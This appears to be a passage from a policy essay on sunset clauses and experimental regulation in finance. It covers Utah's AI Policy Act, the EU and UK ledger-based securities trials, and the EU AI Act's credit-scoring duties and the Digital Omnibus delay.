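John Coffee of Columbia Law School thinks the danger is the opposite of the one Romano describes. He argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that the financial industry usually gets its way because investors are numerous, scattered and badly organized. A crisis briefly changes this, because an ambitious politician can gain by turning public anger into law. Once attention moves on, regulators apply the law half-heartedly and lawmakers eventually weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he traces it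 to the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and describes the later stage as "a death by a thousand cuts".

An expiry date five years after a crisis would fall at about the worst point in that cycle. The industry could end the law by persuading a single chamber to do nothing, instead of having to win many small fights over it. Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain flaws but thinks these usually disappear quickly.

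Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are rich, organized and active all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also finds Coffee inconsistent. If industry controls the agencies that quietly rewrite a law's details, a public review in Congress ought to be an improvement. And if agencies do correct flaws quickly, a review would only speed them up. Coffee's example of a quick correction is the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule, but fixing that rule for the smallest firms took eight years and an act of Congress.

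Romano's argument is more convincing on company governance, where unions and pension funds have strong views and act on them. Coffee is stronger on system-wide harm. He notes that even the usual champions of investors may side with the banks on this issue, because limits on risk can reduce lending and employment. Nobody lobbies full-time to prevent a crash that may never come. Five calm years would also make the rules look unnecessary, even though the rules might be the reason for the calm. For rules of this kind, Breyer's forced vote without automatic expiry looks safer, since it would still produce a public review.

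### Legal certainty

Lawyers have a different worry, that people cannot plan around a law that may expire. Sofia Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that legal certainty has never required laws to stay the same for ever. A law that no longer fits society also creates uncertainty, so some temporary uncertainty may be worth accepting to keep the law up to date.

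*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (2025) notes that tying a law to a point in time can disturb legal certainty to very different degrees. A firm can plan more easily for a fixed date years away than for a clause that ends the law when some event occurs. A fixed date that politicians keep moving at the last minute may be the hardest to plan for.

Romano doubts that the problem is serious in finance, where few projects take as long as developing a drug. She cites the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees American derivatives markets. Congress created it in 1974 as a temporary agency that needs periodic renewal, yet derivatives flourished under it. But traders had good reason to expect renewal, so the example shows that firms can tolerate an expiry date they don't expect to take effect. It offers little reassurance about a date that legislators are meant to take seriously.

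For some innovations, Ranchordás recommends alternatives to temporary rules. In an article on regulating new technology, Ranchordás argues that regulators should sometimes wait until a product is in wide use before making any rules, and at other times should use "sunrise clauses" to set safety limits for a risky technology before it arrives.

### What happens when the date comes

The largest experiment with sunset clauses took place in the American states. In 1976 Colorado passed the first law requiring the legislature to review government agencies or let them close, and other states followed within a few years. Romano counts 35 states that passed such laws, while Gersen says half did. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time, especially for part-time legislators, although more than 20 states still had some version of the law.

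The reviews closed some agencies but no major one. Romano considers them a success on balance, because they also improved how agencies worked. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, thought they had removed only trivial rules that would probably have gone anyway. Both could be right, since closures are a poor measure of a process meant to improve how agencies work. But studies of the reviews are few and mostly qualitative, as Romano acknowledges, and they cannot show what the same agencies would have done without a deadline. Coffee has teased her because her remedy, like the laws she attacks Congress for passing, has little evidence behind it.

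The record in Congress is just as mixed. Gersen found no comprehensive study, but gives examples of almost every possible result.

| Temporary measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers | Congress extended it, and for a time made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring |
| Tax break for legal services that employers provide | Congress let it expire in 1992 |
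| 1994 ban on certain assault weapons | Congress let it expire after ten years, following heavy lobbying by the gun industry's allies |
| Surveillance powers in the 2001 PATRIOT Act | After an intense debate and a three-month extension, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 |

Supporters of sunset clauses have a favourite example in the PATRIOT Act. Congress passed it weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the expiry date forced a real debate once the panic had passed. The debate was intense, but most of the powers survived. With the hiring credit, Congress had exactly the information that a review should produce and ignored it.

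Sceptics have drawn harsher conclusions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged in *Sunrises Without Sunsets* (1995) that sunset provisions had not been very effective. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Law & Liberty's *The Regulatory State on Autopilot* claims that political scientists broadly agree that sunset provisions work only when the coalition behind the original law has fallen apart. Otherwise, legislators use the renewal to pass unrelated measures that could not pass alone. The assault weapons ban fits this account, because a Democratic Congress passed it and a Republican one let it lapse.

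If that is the usual pattern, what happens at an expiry date depends more on elections than on evidence. Better design might help. A publication on emergency laws from Agora, a website on the work of parliaments, finds that sunset clauses do less than they are meant to, and concludes that they protect democracy and legal certainty only if they are well drafted. Romano's tests, panel and forced vote are an attempt at such a design, but no financial law has yet included all of them.

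### Utah's AI statute

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed as Senate Bill 149, took effect on 1 May 2024. ChatGPT had been public for less than 18 months, so lawmakers knew as little about AI as Congress knows about its subject when it legislates in a crisis, though they were not reacting to one.

The act makes companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their generative AI tells people, so a company cannot defend itself by blaming the software. It does not regulate AI in general. As first passed, it also required companies to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with AI. People in occupations licensed by the state's Department of Commerce had to disclose this prominently at the start, without being asked. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

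The act also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which studies chosen topics in a "learning laboratory" and recommends legislation. A company with a promising product can ask the office for temporary relief through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The agreement might lower the fines for breaking a rule, allow time to fix a violation before any penalty, or specify when the company must compensate users. In return, the company has to show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that it will monitor the results. Under the 2024 act, an agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. The agreement therefore combines a regulatory sandbox with an experimentation clause.

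Lawmakers set the act to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect, which was too soon for them to learn much. The office opened in July 2024, and Utah's legislature meets only from January to early March, so members had to decide with about eight months of experience, before any 12-month agreement could have finished. Romano's five or six years would have allowed a proper review, but the AI products in question would have changed greatly by then. Three years might be a reasonable compromise for a law of this kind, and Utah ended up close to that when Senate Bill 332 moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027.

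In the same session, Senate Bill 226 narrowed the disclosure duties. A company now has to disclose its use of AI only if the customer asks clearly and unambiguously. Licensed professionals have to disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that involve sensitive personal data or advice on important decisions. A company is also protected from penalties if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. House Bill 452 added duties for mental health chatbots, including limits on selling users' data and on advertising to them.

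Coffee might point to the weakening of the disclosure duties, which lasted about a year in their original form. The change also has an innocent explanation, since few patients need a formal notice that software is scheduling their dental appointment. The chatbot law tightened regulation and is the best sign of learning. The office had chosen mental health as its first topic, and its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a chatbot for teenagers. Lawmakers then regulated the products that the office had been studying.

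It is hard to credit the expiry date with any of this. The legislature meets every year and could have passed both of those bills without one, and the bill that dealt with the expiry date did little except move it. The 2024 act also did not include most of what Romano considers essential. The office reports to a legislative committee each year, but no independent panel reviews the act and no stated test determines whether it deserves renewal. The date may still have encouraged the office to produce something useful quickly, because it put the office's existence at risk. If lawmakers keep the 2027 date, they will have to decide whether to renew the act in the session that opens that January, this time with results from completed agreements. They could make that review more serious by publishing, for each agreement, which rule the state relaxed, how many people used the product and what went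 wrong.

A regulator could also loosen its oversight gradually instead of relying on a single date. Suppose a state let a company's AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, check each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

In this design the safeguards expire in steps, as evidence builds up. The case numbers are reasonable for acne cream. If the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a clean first stage makes a rate above 3 per cent unlikely. After 500 clean cases, a rate above about 0.6 per cent is similarly unlikely. A physician can also spot a bad prescription at once. A lender, however, could approve 500 loans in a day and not find out for a year or more how many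 customers cannot repay. Steps based on the number of cases would then remove the safeguards before there was any evidence, so a financial regulator would need to wait for outcomes.

Utah's act covers only part of finance. Its disclosure rules apply to conversations with generative AI, not to a model that scores a loan application without interacting with the customer. The 2025 definition of a high-risk interaction includes collecting financial data and giving financial advice, but only people in occupations licensed by the Department of Commerce, such as accountants and mortgage loan officers, have to disclose their use of AI without being asked. Other state agencies regulate banks and insurers, so a bank mainly has to disclose that its chatbot is AI when a customer asks.

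The relief agreements have attracted most attention in health care, and they would be of limited use to a bank. The office can relax only Utah's own rules, and only if the agency that enforces them agrees. Many of the rules that matter most for AI in finance are federal, including those on lending discrimination, securities and deposit insurance. Utah could not exempt a bank from explaining its loan refusals, for example, because federal law requires the explanation.

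## Temporary regimes for trading securities on distributed ledgers in the EU and UK

The EU and the UK have both opened temporary regimes for securities markets that run on distributed ledgers. Utah's relief agreements last a year or two, which may be long enough to test a chatbot, but a new securities market takes longer to build and has to attract companies and investors before anyone can learn much from it. There had been hardly any trading under the EU regime when the EU's regulator reviewed it in 2025.

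A distributed ledger is a record of transactions copied across several computers, which follow a set procedure to keep their copies in agreement. When someone sells a share recorded on one, the trade and its settlement, the exchange of the share for the buyer's money, can happen in a single step. In conventional markets, a trading venue matches buyers with sellers, and a separate institution, a central securities depository, records who owns what and exchanges the securities for cash, usually a day or two later. EU law assumes this division, which lawmakers favoured because it encourages specialisation and competition. EU law also generally requires private investors to trade through a bank or broker. A platform that did both jobs on a ledger and dealt directly with the public would therefore conflict with many rules.

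### Who can apply and which rules they can avoid

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU created the distributed ledger technology (DLT) Pilot Regime in *Regulation (EU) 2022/858* (2022). They thought it was too early to rewrite financial law for a technology that had been used for so little trading, and wanted evidence first. The regime has applied since 23 March 2023.

Investment firms and stock exchange operators can apply to run a ledger-based trading venue, and depositories can apply to run a settlement system. Any of them can apply to combine the two. A newcomer can apply for an ordinary licence at the same time, and the national regulator then does not assess it against the requirements from which it wants an exemption. The regulator has 90 working days to decide on a complete application. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators,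 can give a non-binding opinion, which is not made public.

The exemptions work like an experimentation clause with a fixed menu:

| Rule that a regulator can waive | What the operator must do instead |
|---|---|
| Private investors must trade through a bank or broker | Admit only people with enough competence and experience, who have given informed consent and do not use high-frequency trading |
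| Venues must report transactions | Keep full records and give regulators direct access to them |
| Depositories must record securities in conventional accounts | Ensure that the ledger always matches the number of securities issued, and keep each client's holdings separate |
| Settlement must happen in a system with special legal protection if a participant goes bankrupt | Settle within two business days and reduce the risks from bankruptcy in other ways |
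| Rules on the cash side of settlement | Deliver securities only against payment, using central bank money where that is practical and available |
| Depositories must give one another access | Show that links to older systems are incompatible or too expensive, and open the system to other ledger-based operators |

An operator has to show that each exemption is proportionate, is justified by the use of a ledger, and will not extend to the operator's conventional business. The regulator can add conditions that serve the purpose of the waived rule. These requirements are stricter than a general permission to experiment, and they should produce a useful record of which rules hinder the technology.

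### Size limits and the exit plan

The regime covers shares in companies worth less than €500 million, bond issues of less than €1 billion, and simple funds with less than €500 million in assets. A platform cannot admit a new security if that would bring its total to €6 billion. If the total reaches €9 billion, the operator has to begin moving out of the regime. The gap leaves room for prices to rise, but a 50 per cent rise in the market could still push a platform that is close to €6 billion over the upper limit, even if it adds no securities. National regulators can set lower limits.

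The operator is liable for lost money or securities up to their market value, unless it proves that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss. It must keep clients' assets separate from its own, and the regulator can require it to hold extra capital or buy insurance. It reports on the platform's size every month and on trading, technical problems and legal difficulties every six months.

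Every operator must publish a plan for how it would wind down or move its securities to a conventional system. An operator with no such system must try to arrange for another company to take over, and the arrangement must be in place within five years of the permission. A depository asked to take over has three months to answer and cannot refuse merely because it would lose market share. CSD Prague, the Czech depository, plans to move its securities into ordinary accounts or, where applicable, issue paper certificates. These protections are stronger than the FCA's sandbox usually needs, because an investor can lose much more if the record of ownership fails than if a savings app closes.

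### An end date for operators but not for the regime

The regime has no sunset clause. It continues until lawmakers change or end it, but each operator's permission lasts at most six years.

The law's wording is confusing about whether the pilot regime has an end date. Under its preamble, permissions are valid only "for the duration of the pilot regime", and one option for the regime's future is an extension of up to three years. Both would make sense only if the regime had an end date, but no article sets one. Experts have both understated and overstated the time limits. Mondaq's *EU's DLT Pilot Regime*, a legal commentary, describes the permissions as not time-bound, although the Regulation caps them at six years. ESMA has called for lawmakers to remove "the sunset clause", apparently meaning that six-year cap.

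The law contains a review clause. ESMA had until 24 March 2026 to report on how the regime was working and recommend whether to continue it. The European Commission then had three months to report on whether to extend, widen, amend or end the regime, or make it permanent. A firm considering an application in 2023 therefore knew when the review would take place, but not whether it would still be allowed to operate in 2030.

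### Three licences and very little trading

ESMA published its review of the EU regime in June 2025, nine months early (ESMA, 2025). By the end of May, it had three authorised operators to study. The first was authorised in October 2024, almost 19 months after the regime began.

| Operator | Type | What it had done by 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CSD Prague | Settlement system | Six share issues worth about €11.9 million and one debt issue worth €401 |
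| 21X, Frankfurt | Combined trading and settlement | One debt issue of up to $500 million |
| 360X, Frankfurt | Trading venue | Not yet open |

These figures overstate how much the regime had tested. CSD Prague began with a ledger on a single computer that it controlled. It added a second computer after ESMA recommended one, but a company in the same group runs it, so the ledger is hardly distributed. 360X does not use a ledger for trading. It planned to list securities that Clearstream, a large German depository, records on a ledger and settles in its conventional system, and it asked for no exemptions. 21X was the only real test of the combined model, and it had been open for ten days when ESMA stopped collecting data.

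21X runs on Polygon, a public blockchain, but only approved users can trade. Private investors can join directly after identity checks and an assessment of their knowledge. Programs on the blockchain match orders and exchange securities for digital money, and 21X can switch off any that are faulty.

ESMA saw no market abuse or significant volatility and judged the danger to the financial system low, mainly because the platforms were small and had few links to the rest of it. This is reassuring about the existing platforms but is little guide to the risks of larger ones. No regulator had refused or withdrawn a permission. ESMA acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to assess the regime's risks and effectiveness, and that it had not formally assessed the impact of its own proposals.

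In *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, Ahern names rapid feedback as an advantage of small-scale experiments. The EU pilot was small, but its feedback was not rapid. Its most useful result was the exemptions that CSD Prague and 21X requested, which show which rules a ledger-based operator finds hardest to meet. Lawmakers could have learned much of that by asking firms to draft applications.

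### Why so few firms joined

Firms and national regulators told ESMA that the size limits were too restrictive, and several potential applicants called them the main deterrent. Adan, a French association for the digital asset industry, also blames the regime's narrow scope. But no operator had come close to the overall limit. CSD Prague had used about 0.2 per cent of its €6 billion, and even the full amount of 21X's debt issue would have used less than a tenth. If the limits held the regime back, they did so by deterring firms that could see in advance that a platform would never be large enough to cover its costs. The limits on individual securities may matter more than the overall limit, because they exclude the shares of the largest companies, which big investors trade most.

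Another possible cause is uncertainty about how long the regime would last, which ESMA thought might be putting off larger companies even though the Commission had tried to reassure them in 2024. This effect is hard to measure because companies that never apply leave no record of their reasons. But the worry was reasonable, since a platform that outgrew the limits had no permanent licence designed for it to move to. ESMA called the resulting duty to wind down counterproductive for everyone involved.

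The lack of a good way to pay is the best documented problem, because it affected the operators that did join. Settling on a ledger in one step requires money that can move at the same moment as the security. Large investors prefer central bank money, which carries no risk that the issuer will fail, but neither CSD Prague nor 21X had access to it for live settlement. CSD Prague used money at commercial banks instead, and 21X used e-money tokens, which are digital claims on a licensed company that promises to redeem them for ordinary money. 360X put its application on hold because it could find no ledger-based settlement system that met the legal requirements, a problem that higher size limits would not have solved. It resumed only when Clearstream's system became an option.

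Applications also took a long time, platforms were expensive to build, and they had no live links to conventional depositories or payment systems. Ledgers may also not yet be much better than the systems they would replace. Conventional settlement is slow but works, and it lets large traders offset purchases against sales so that they need less cash. The industry pays less attention to this possibility, and firms that want looser rules have an incentive to blame the rules. The pilot cannot show whether weak demand or strict limits were responsible, because either would produce a nearly empty market.

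### How a small trial discourages investment

The features that made the pilot safe also made it a poor investment. As an invented example, suppose a platform costs €20 million to build and earns 0.04 per cent a year, after running costs, on the securities it holds. At the €6 billion limit, that is €2.4 million a year. The platform fills up gradually and is half full on average during its six-year permission, so it earns €7.2 million in that time. If the regulator then lets it stay open for another nine years at the limit, it earns a further €21.6 million. Ignoring interest, the platform is worth building only if:

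7.2 + p × 21.6 > 20

Here p is the chance that the platform can stay open, and it has to be above 59 per cent. If the limit were twice as high and the platform still filled up at the same rate, all the earnings would double, and a p of 13 per cent would be enough.

A tight limit and an uncertain future therefore make each other more damaging. A firm will accept a small trial if it expects to stay, or a short one if it can grow quickly, but it has little reason to build for a market that is small and may close.

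The regulator also learns less, because firms decide not to make the investments it wanted to study. The pilot may still attract companies that can take part cheaply. Two of the first three operators could do so, since CSD Prague already ran a depository and 360X relied on Clearstream's. A pilot can then appear to work while testing only modest versions of the technology. Dealers could not opt out of the SEC's tick trial, but joining the EU's pilot is voluntary, so here the problem reduces the number of participants as well as changing how they behave.

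This is also a limitation of the hard cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Their argument concerns a firm that expands step by step. If a firm must instead spend €20 million before its first customer arrives, a cap that is appropriate for the risk may be too low for the firm to start.

The example suggests that a regulator should be more willing to relax the time limit than the size limit. Raising the size limit immediately puts more money at risk, while promising that a sound platform can stay open does not immediately expose more investors. The regulator can also keep its power to close a platform with a serious flaw. The drawback of an open-ended permission is the Collingridge dilemma, since a platform that has held people's securities for 15 years is much harder to close than one that has held them for five.

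### Proposals for a much larger regime

ESMA recommended that lawmakers make the regime permanent and drop the six-year cap on permissions, so that early entrants would take less risk. It also recommended higher size limits, and suggested letting national regulators set them for each platform and raise them in steps if the risks did not materialise. Limits on private forms of money would stay until central bank money was available. More complex products could enter the regime, but mainly for professional investors.

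ESMA left open what should come after the pilot. Successful platforms might move to a permanent licence under amended ordinary law, or the pilot might become a permanent regime for ledger-based markets. A permanent pilot would come close to creating the two parallel systems that the 2022 Regulation had warned against.

The Commission proposed amendments on 4 December 2025 as part of a large package on capital markets. The amendments would widen the regime, make it more flexible and remove the time limits on permissions, according to the Council presidency's discussion paper *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026). The Council, which represents member governments, agreed its position on the package on 9 October 2026, as it announced in *Savings and investments union* (2026). In December, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a version that would raise the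 pilot's threshold to €300 billion, according to Asset Servicing Times' *ECON votes to adopt MISP*. ESMA would also take over direct supervision of combined trading and settlement systems. The vote included a mandate to negotiate with the Council, as the centre-right EPP Group announced. The 2022 limits remain in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

A threshold of €300 billion would be 50 times the present €6 billion. The pilot's results cannot justify such an increase, since ESMA's review showed mainly that the pilot had produced little evidence. There is a reasonable argument for some increase, because the €6 billion figure was a guess and may have prevented the pilot from producing evidence. But that argument supports raising the threshold in steps, each depending on the results of the last, which is close to what ESMA suggested.

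Progress on the other obstacles may better show whether the technology is useful. The European Central Bank plans to accept some assets on licensed ledger platforms as collateral from June 2027, according to Cryptured's *ECB sets June 2027 plan for DLT collateral expansion* (2026). The assets would have to meet the usual criteria, and the platforms would need a link to the central banks' settlement system. Banks would have more reason to hold such securities, since they could borrow against them. In November 2026 the European Commission sought members for a group to agree on technical standards, which could help platforms connect to one another.

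Larger companies have started to join even under the old limits. Boerse Stuttgart Group, which runs a major German stock exchange, received a permission for its settlement platform Seturion in October 2026, as reported in Asset Servicing Times' *Boerse Stuttgart Group receives DLT TSS licence*. It may expect the limits to rise soon, but Adan fears that arguments over the rest of the package could delay the changes until about 2030. The permission held by CSD Prague, the first participant, can last until October 2030 at the latest, so a delay that long would bring it close to expiry before CSD Prague knew what rules would follow.

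### The UK's Digital Securities Sandbox

The UK's scheme, the Digital Securities Sandbox, gives officials more freedom to change the rules during the trial than the EU's does. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can modify or disapply parts of existing legislation for participating firms. The Bank of England and the FCA run the sandbox and opened it to applications in September 2024. ESMA notes that they can set aside detailed rules case by case, whereas EU regulators can grant only the exemptions listed in the Regulation. It doubts that the EU could easily copy this, because 30 national regulators might treat similar firms differently.

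The FCA's ordinary sandbox mostly helps firms work within existing law, whereas this one is meant to produce new law. Firms in it first test their systems without live business, then trade real securities within low limits, and can later apply for higher ones. At the end, they can seek full authorisation under permanent rules.

This design solves part of the investment problem, because growth leads to a higher limit and eventually a permanent licence instead of a duty to wind down. The Treasury can also make successful changes permanent through regulations, after reporting to Parliament, without a new act. That should be quicker than the EU's procedure, in which amendments to the pilot have to wait for agreement on a whole capital markets package. However, it gives Parliament less scrutiny of rules that decide who legally owns a security.

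But the British scheme has a firmer end date than the EU's. It is due to close in January 2029 unless the Treasury extends it, so a firm that applied on the first day had a little over four years to pass the tests, build a business and qualify under rules that did not yet exist. A firm that takes two years to go live would have even less time to earn back its costs than under the EU's six-year permission.

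The sandbox has stages, and a firm that has entered it may still be testing and have no customers, so the number of firms admitted is a poor measure of whether the market works. The value of securities issued and the amount of trading after issue would be better measures. The government has tried to create some of this activity itself by announcing, in November 2024, a pilot digital bond to be issued through the sandbox. A government bond could attract large investors who would ignore a small company's shares, and it gives platforms a reason to build before private demand is certain. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because investors may buy the bond for the government's creditworthiness despite the ledger.

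## The EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring and insurance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for every firm that uses AI to decide who can borrow or what people pay for life and health insurance, whereas its pilot regime for securities relaxes rules for the few firms that volunteer. Lawmakers passed the Act before anyone had written the technical standards explaining how to comply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no lender has had to follow them yet.

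### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on those it lists as "high-risk". Two of the high-risk uses concern finance: evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

*Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and that AI may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. Lenders discriminated long before they had AI, so lawmakers were responding at least partly to a known problem. But in 2024 they could not know whether newer models would reduce discrimination or worsen it, or which safeguards would work.

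The European Commission proposed more precise boundaries in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026):

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for mortgages, ordinary loans or credit card limits | Yes |
| Scoring people for leisure loans, premium credit cards or loans to buy securities | No |
| Setting a loan's interest rate | Only if the same system also assesses creditworthiness |
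| Detecting fraud in loan applications | No |
| Accepting and pricing customers for life, health or long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Deciding whether a health insurance claim is valid | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to justify. A high interest rate can prevent someone from borrowing just as a refusal does, so a lender that accepts almost everyone could discriminate mainly through a separate pricing model, which would not be high-risk. An insurer would face strict rules for AI that sets a patient's premium, but not for AI that rejects the patient's claim for an operation.

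### One lender's scoring model

As an invented example, suppose a bank builds an AI model to score applicants for personal loans and launches it in January 2028. The bank is both the model's provider, because it developed the model, and its deployer, because it uses it. Each role has its own duties, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with the latest changes. As provider, the bank must:

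1. work out how the model could harm applicants, reduce those risks and test the result;
2. train the model on data that represents the people it will score, and check the data for bias;
3. write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs;
4. design the system so that trained staff can understand its scores, overrule them and stop it;
5. declare that the model complies and register it in an EU database.

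The bank certifies the model itself before launch, without needing approval from an outside body, and a supervisor may inspect it later. This is much lighter than the licence Omarova wanted for complex financial products.

As deployer, the bank must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights, and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. The Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers suggests what a good assessment might look like. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights. A bank that used this method could not offset discrimination with strong data protection.

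After launch, the bank has to monitor the model, report serious incidents and tell applicants that it uses AI. Rejected applicants can ask the bank to explain the model's role in the decision. Breaking the main rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Checking for bias may be the hardest duty, because the Act does not set a measure of fairness. Suppose a bank's model sorts applicants into a low-risk band, where 95 per cent would repay, and a high-risk band, where 60 per cent would. These rates are the same for two ethnic groups, and the bank lends only to the low-risk band.

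| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants in the low-risk band | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 760 | 475 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 120 | 300 |
| Share of good payers who get no loan | 14% | 39% |

The bank and a rejected applicant could both use correct figures and still disagree about whether the model is fair. The bank could point out that a score means the same thing whichever group the applicant belongs to, and the applicant could respond that good payers in group B are nearly three times as likely to be rejected. A technical standard could at least settle which figures a bank has to calculate and report.

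To calculate them, the bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law makes this difficult. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, provided they protect it and delete it afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A bank can now also use such data to check a separate pricing model for bias, though the permission does not require it to.

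### How the duties fit bank supervision

Bank supervisors might not notice the gap between the two groups. They mainly want to know whether a model predicts losses accurately, since bad predictions can make a bank fail. In the example, the predictions are accurate and the people who lose out are not customers.

National financial supervisors enforce the Act in most cases, because they already know the banks and their models. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems built on general-purpose models, but financial supervisors still oversee those that financial institutions provide. To avoid some duplication, the Act treats a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance as meeting most of the Act's quality management requirements. The bank must still follow its rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

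The overlap is more awkward for the models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The Act does not treat these models as high-risk if they are used only for that purpose. But banks are expected under banking law to use their internal ratings in lending decisions too, so that they have a reason to get the ratings right. Under the *Draft Guidelines*, a single system used for both purposes is high-risk. If a separate scoring system uses the capital model's output, only the scoring system is high-risk.

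A bank could exploit this by adding a simple scoring system on top of a complex capital model, so that the Act didn't cover the model that did most of the analysis. The Commission says supervisors should judge case by case whether there are really two systems. That is sensible, but it requires supervisors to understand how the models fit together, and different countries may reach different conclusions.

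### Powers to update the Act

The Act also lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list or remove them without the delay of proposing a new law. The Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing. If it makes a change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

The Commission can add a new use only if it falls within one of the eight areas already on the list and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. It could probably add loan pricing, because access to essential private services is one of the eight areas. It could not add trading systems on the grounds that they might worsen a crash, because securities trading is in none of the areas and damage to the financial system is not one of the harms that count. The EU would therefore need a new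 law, rather than the quick procedure, to address system-wide harm.

By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the list needs new areas, and by 2 August 2029 it must evaluate the whole Act. The Omnibus delayed the duties but not these deadlines, so the Commission will have eight months of experience with credit scoring before the report instead of two years, and 20 months before the evaluation instead of three years. Many bad loans take longer than eight months to default, so the report will come too early to show much about lending.

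Technical standards are another way to keep the rules current, because experts can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. The Act sets goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and a firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, the area where banks need the least help.

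The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. These models also complicate a bank's position, because a bank that builds its scoring system on an outside supplier's model is responsible for a system it cannot fully inspect.

The Omnibus specifies what the supplier of an AI system must provide when a customer turns that system into a high-risk one, including documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. But suppliers can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. A bank would then need a separate agreement with the supplier, or a different system. If the main suppliers all ruled out credit scoring, small lenders would have little power to change their minds.

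### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Under the proposal, the duties for credit scoring would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council removed that condition and set 2 December 2027 as the fixed start date. Firms can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the duties will apply then even if the standards aren't ready.

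Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Provision | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk AI in credit scoring and in life and health insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
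| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one AI sandbox operating in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay may matter for much longer than 16 months. If a private lender already uses a model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the lender significantly changes the model's design. The bank in the example could therefore avoid those duties for years by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The *Draft Guidelines* suggest that the test for a significant change should take account of what banking rules already treat as a material change to a capital model. Routine retraining might not count as a significant change.

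The exemption for existing systems would be better with a time limit. The Act already sets one for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. There is a case for exempting existing systems, since rebuilding them is expensive and their owners broke no rule when they launched them. But an exemption with no end date rewards banks for launching early and then leaving an ageing model unchanged. It also makes the Collingridge dilemma worse by protecting the systems that people already depend on.

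### Timely correction or premature law?

Supporters of the Omnibus see it as good anticipatory regulation. Lawmakers noticed that standards and national authorities were not ready, so they kept the duties but moved the deadline before firms had to spend money guessing how to comply. They also banned nudification apps, which had spread since the Act passed, in the same law. Banks were pleased with the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but the rules on telling customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026.

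In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has avoided the real problem, which is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they have only given the EU more time.

She is right that a delay cannot fix a bad rule, but there is no evidence yet that the rules for credit scoring are bad. The EU learned that its own preparations were late, but because no bank has had to follow the rules, it could not learn whether they reduce discrimination or what they cost. The Omnibus is therefore a weak example of the planned learning that Bennear and Wiener recommend.

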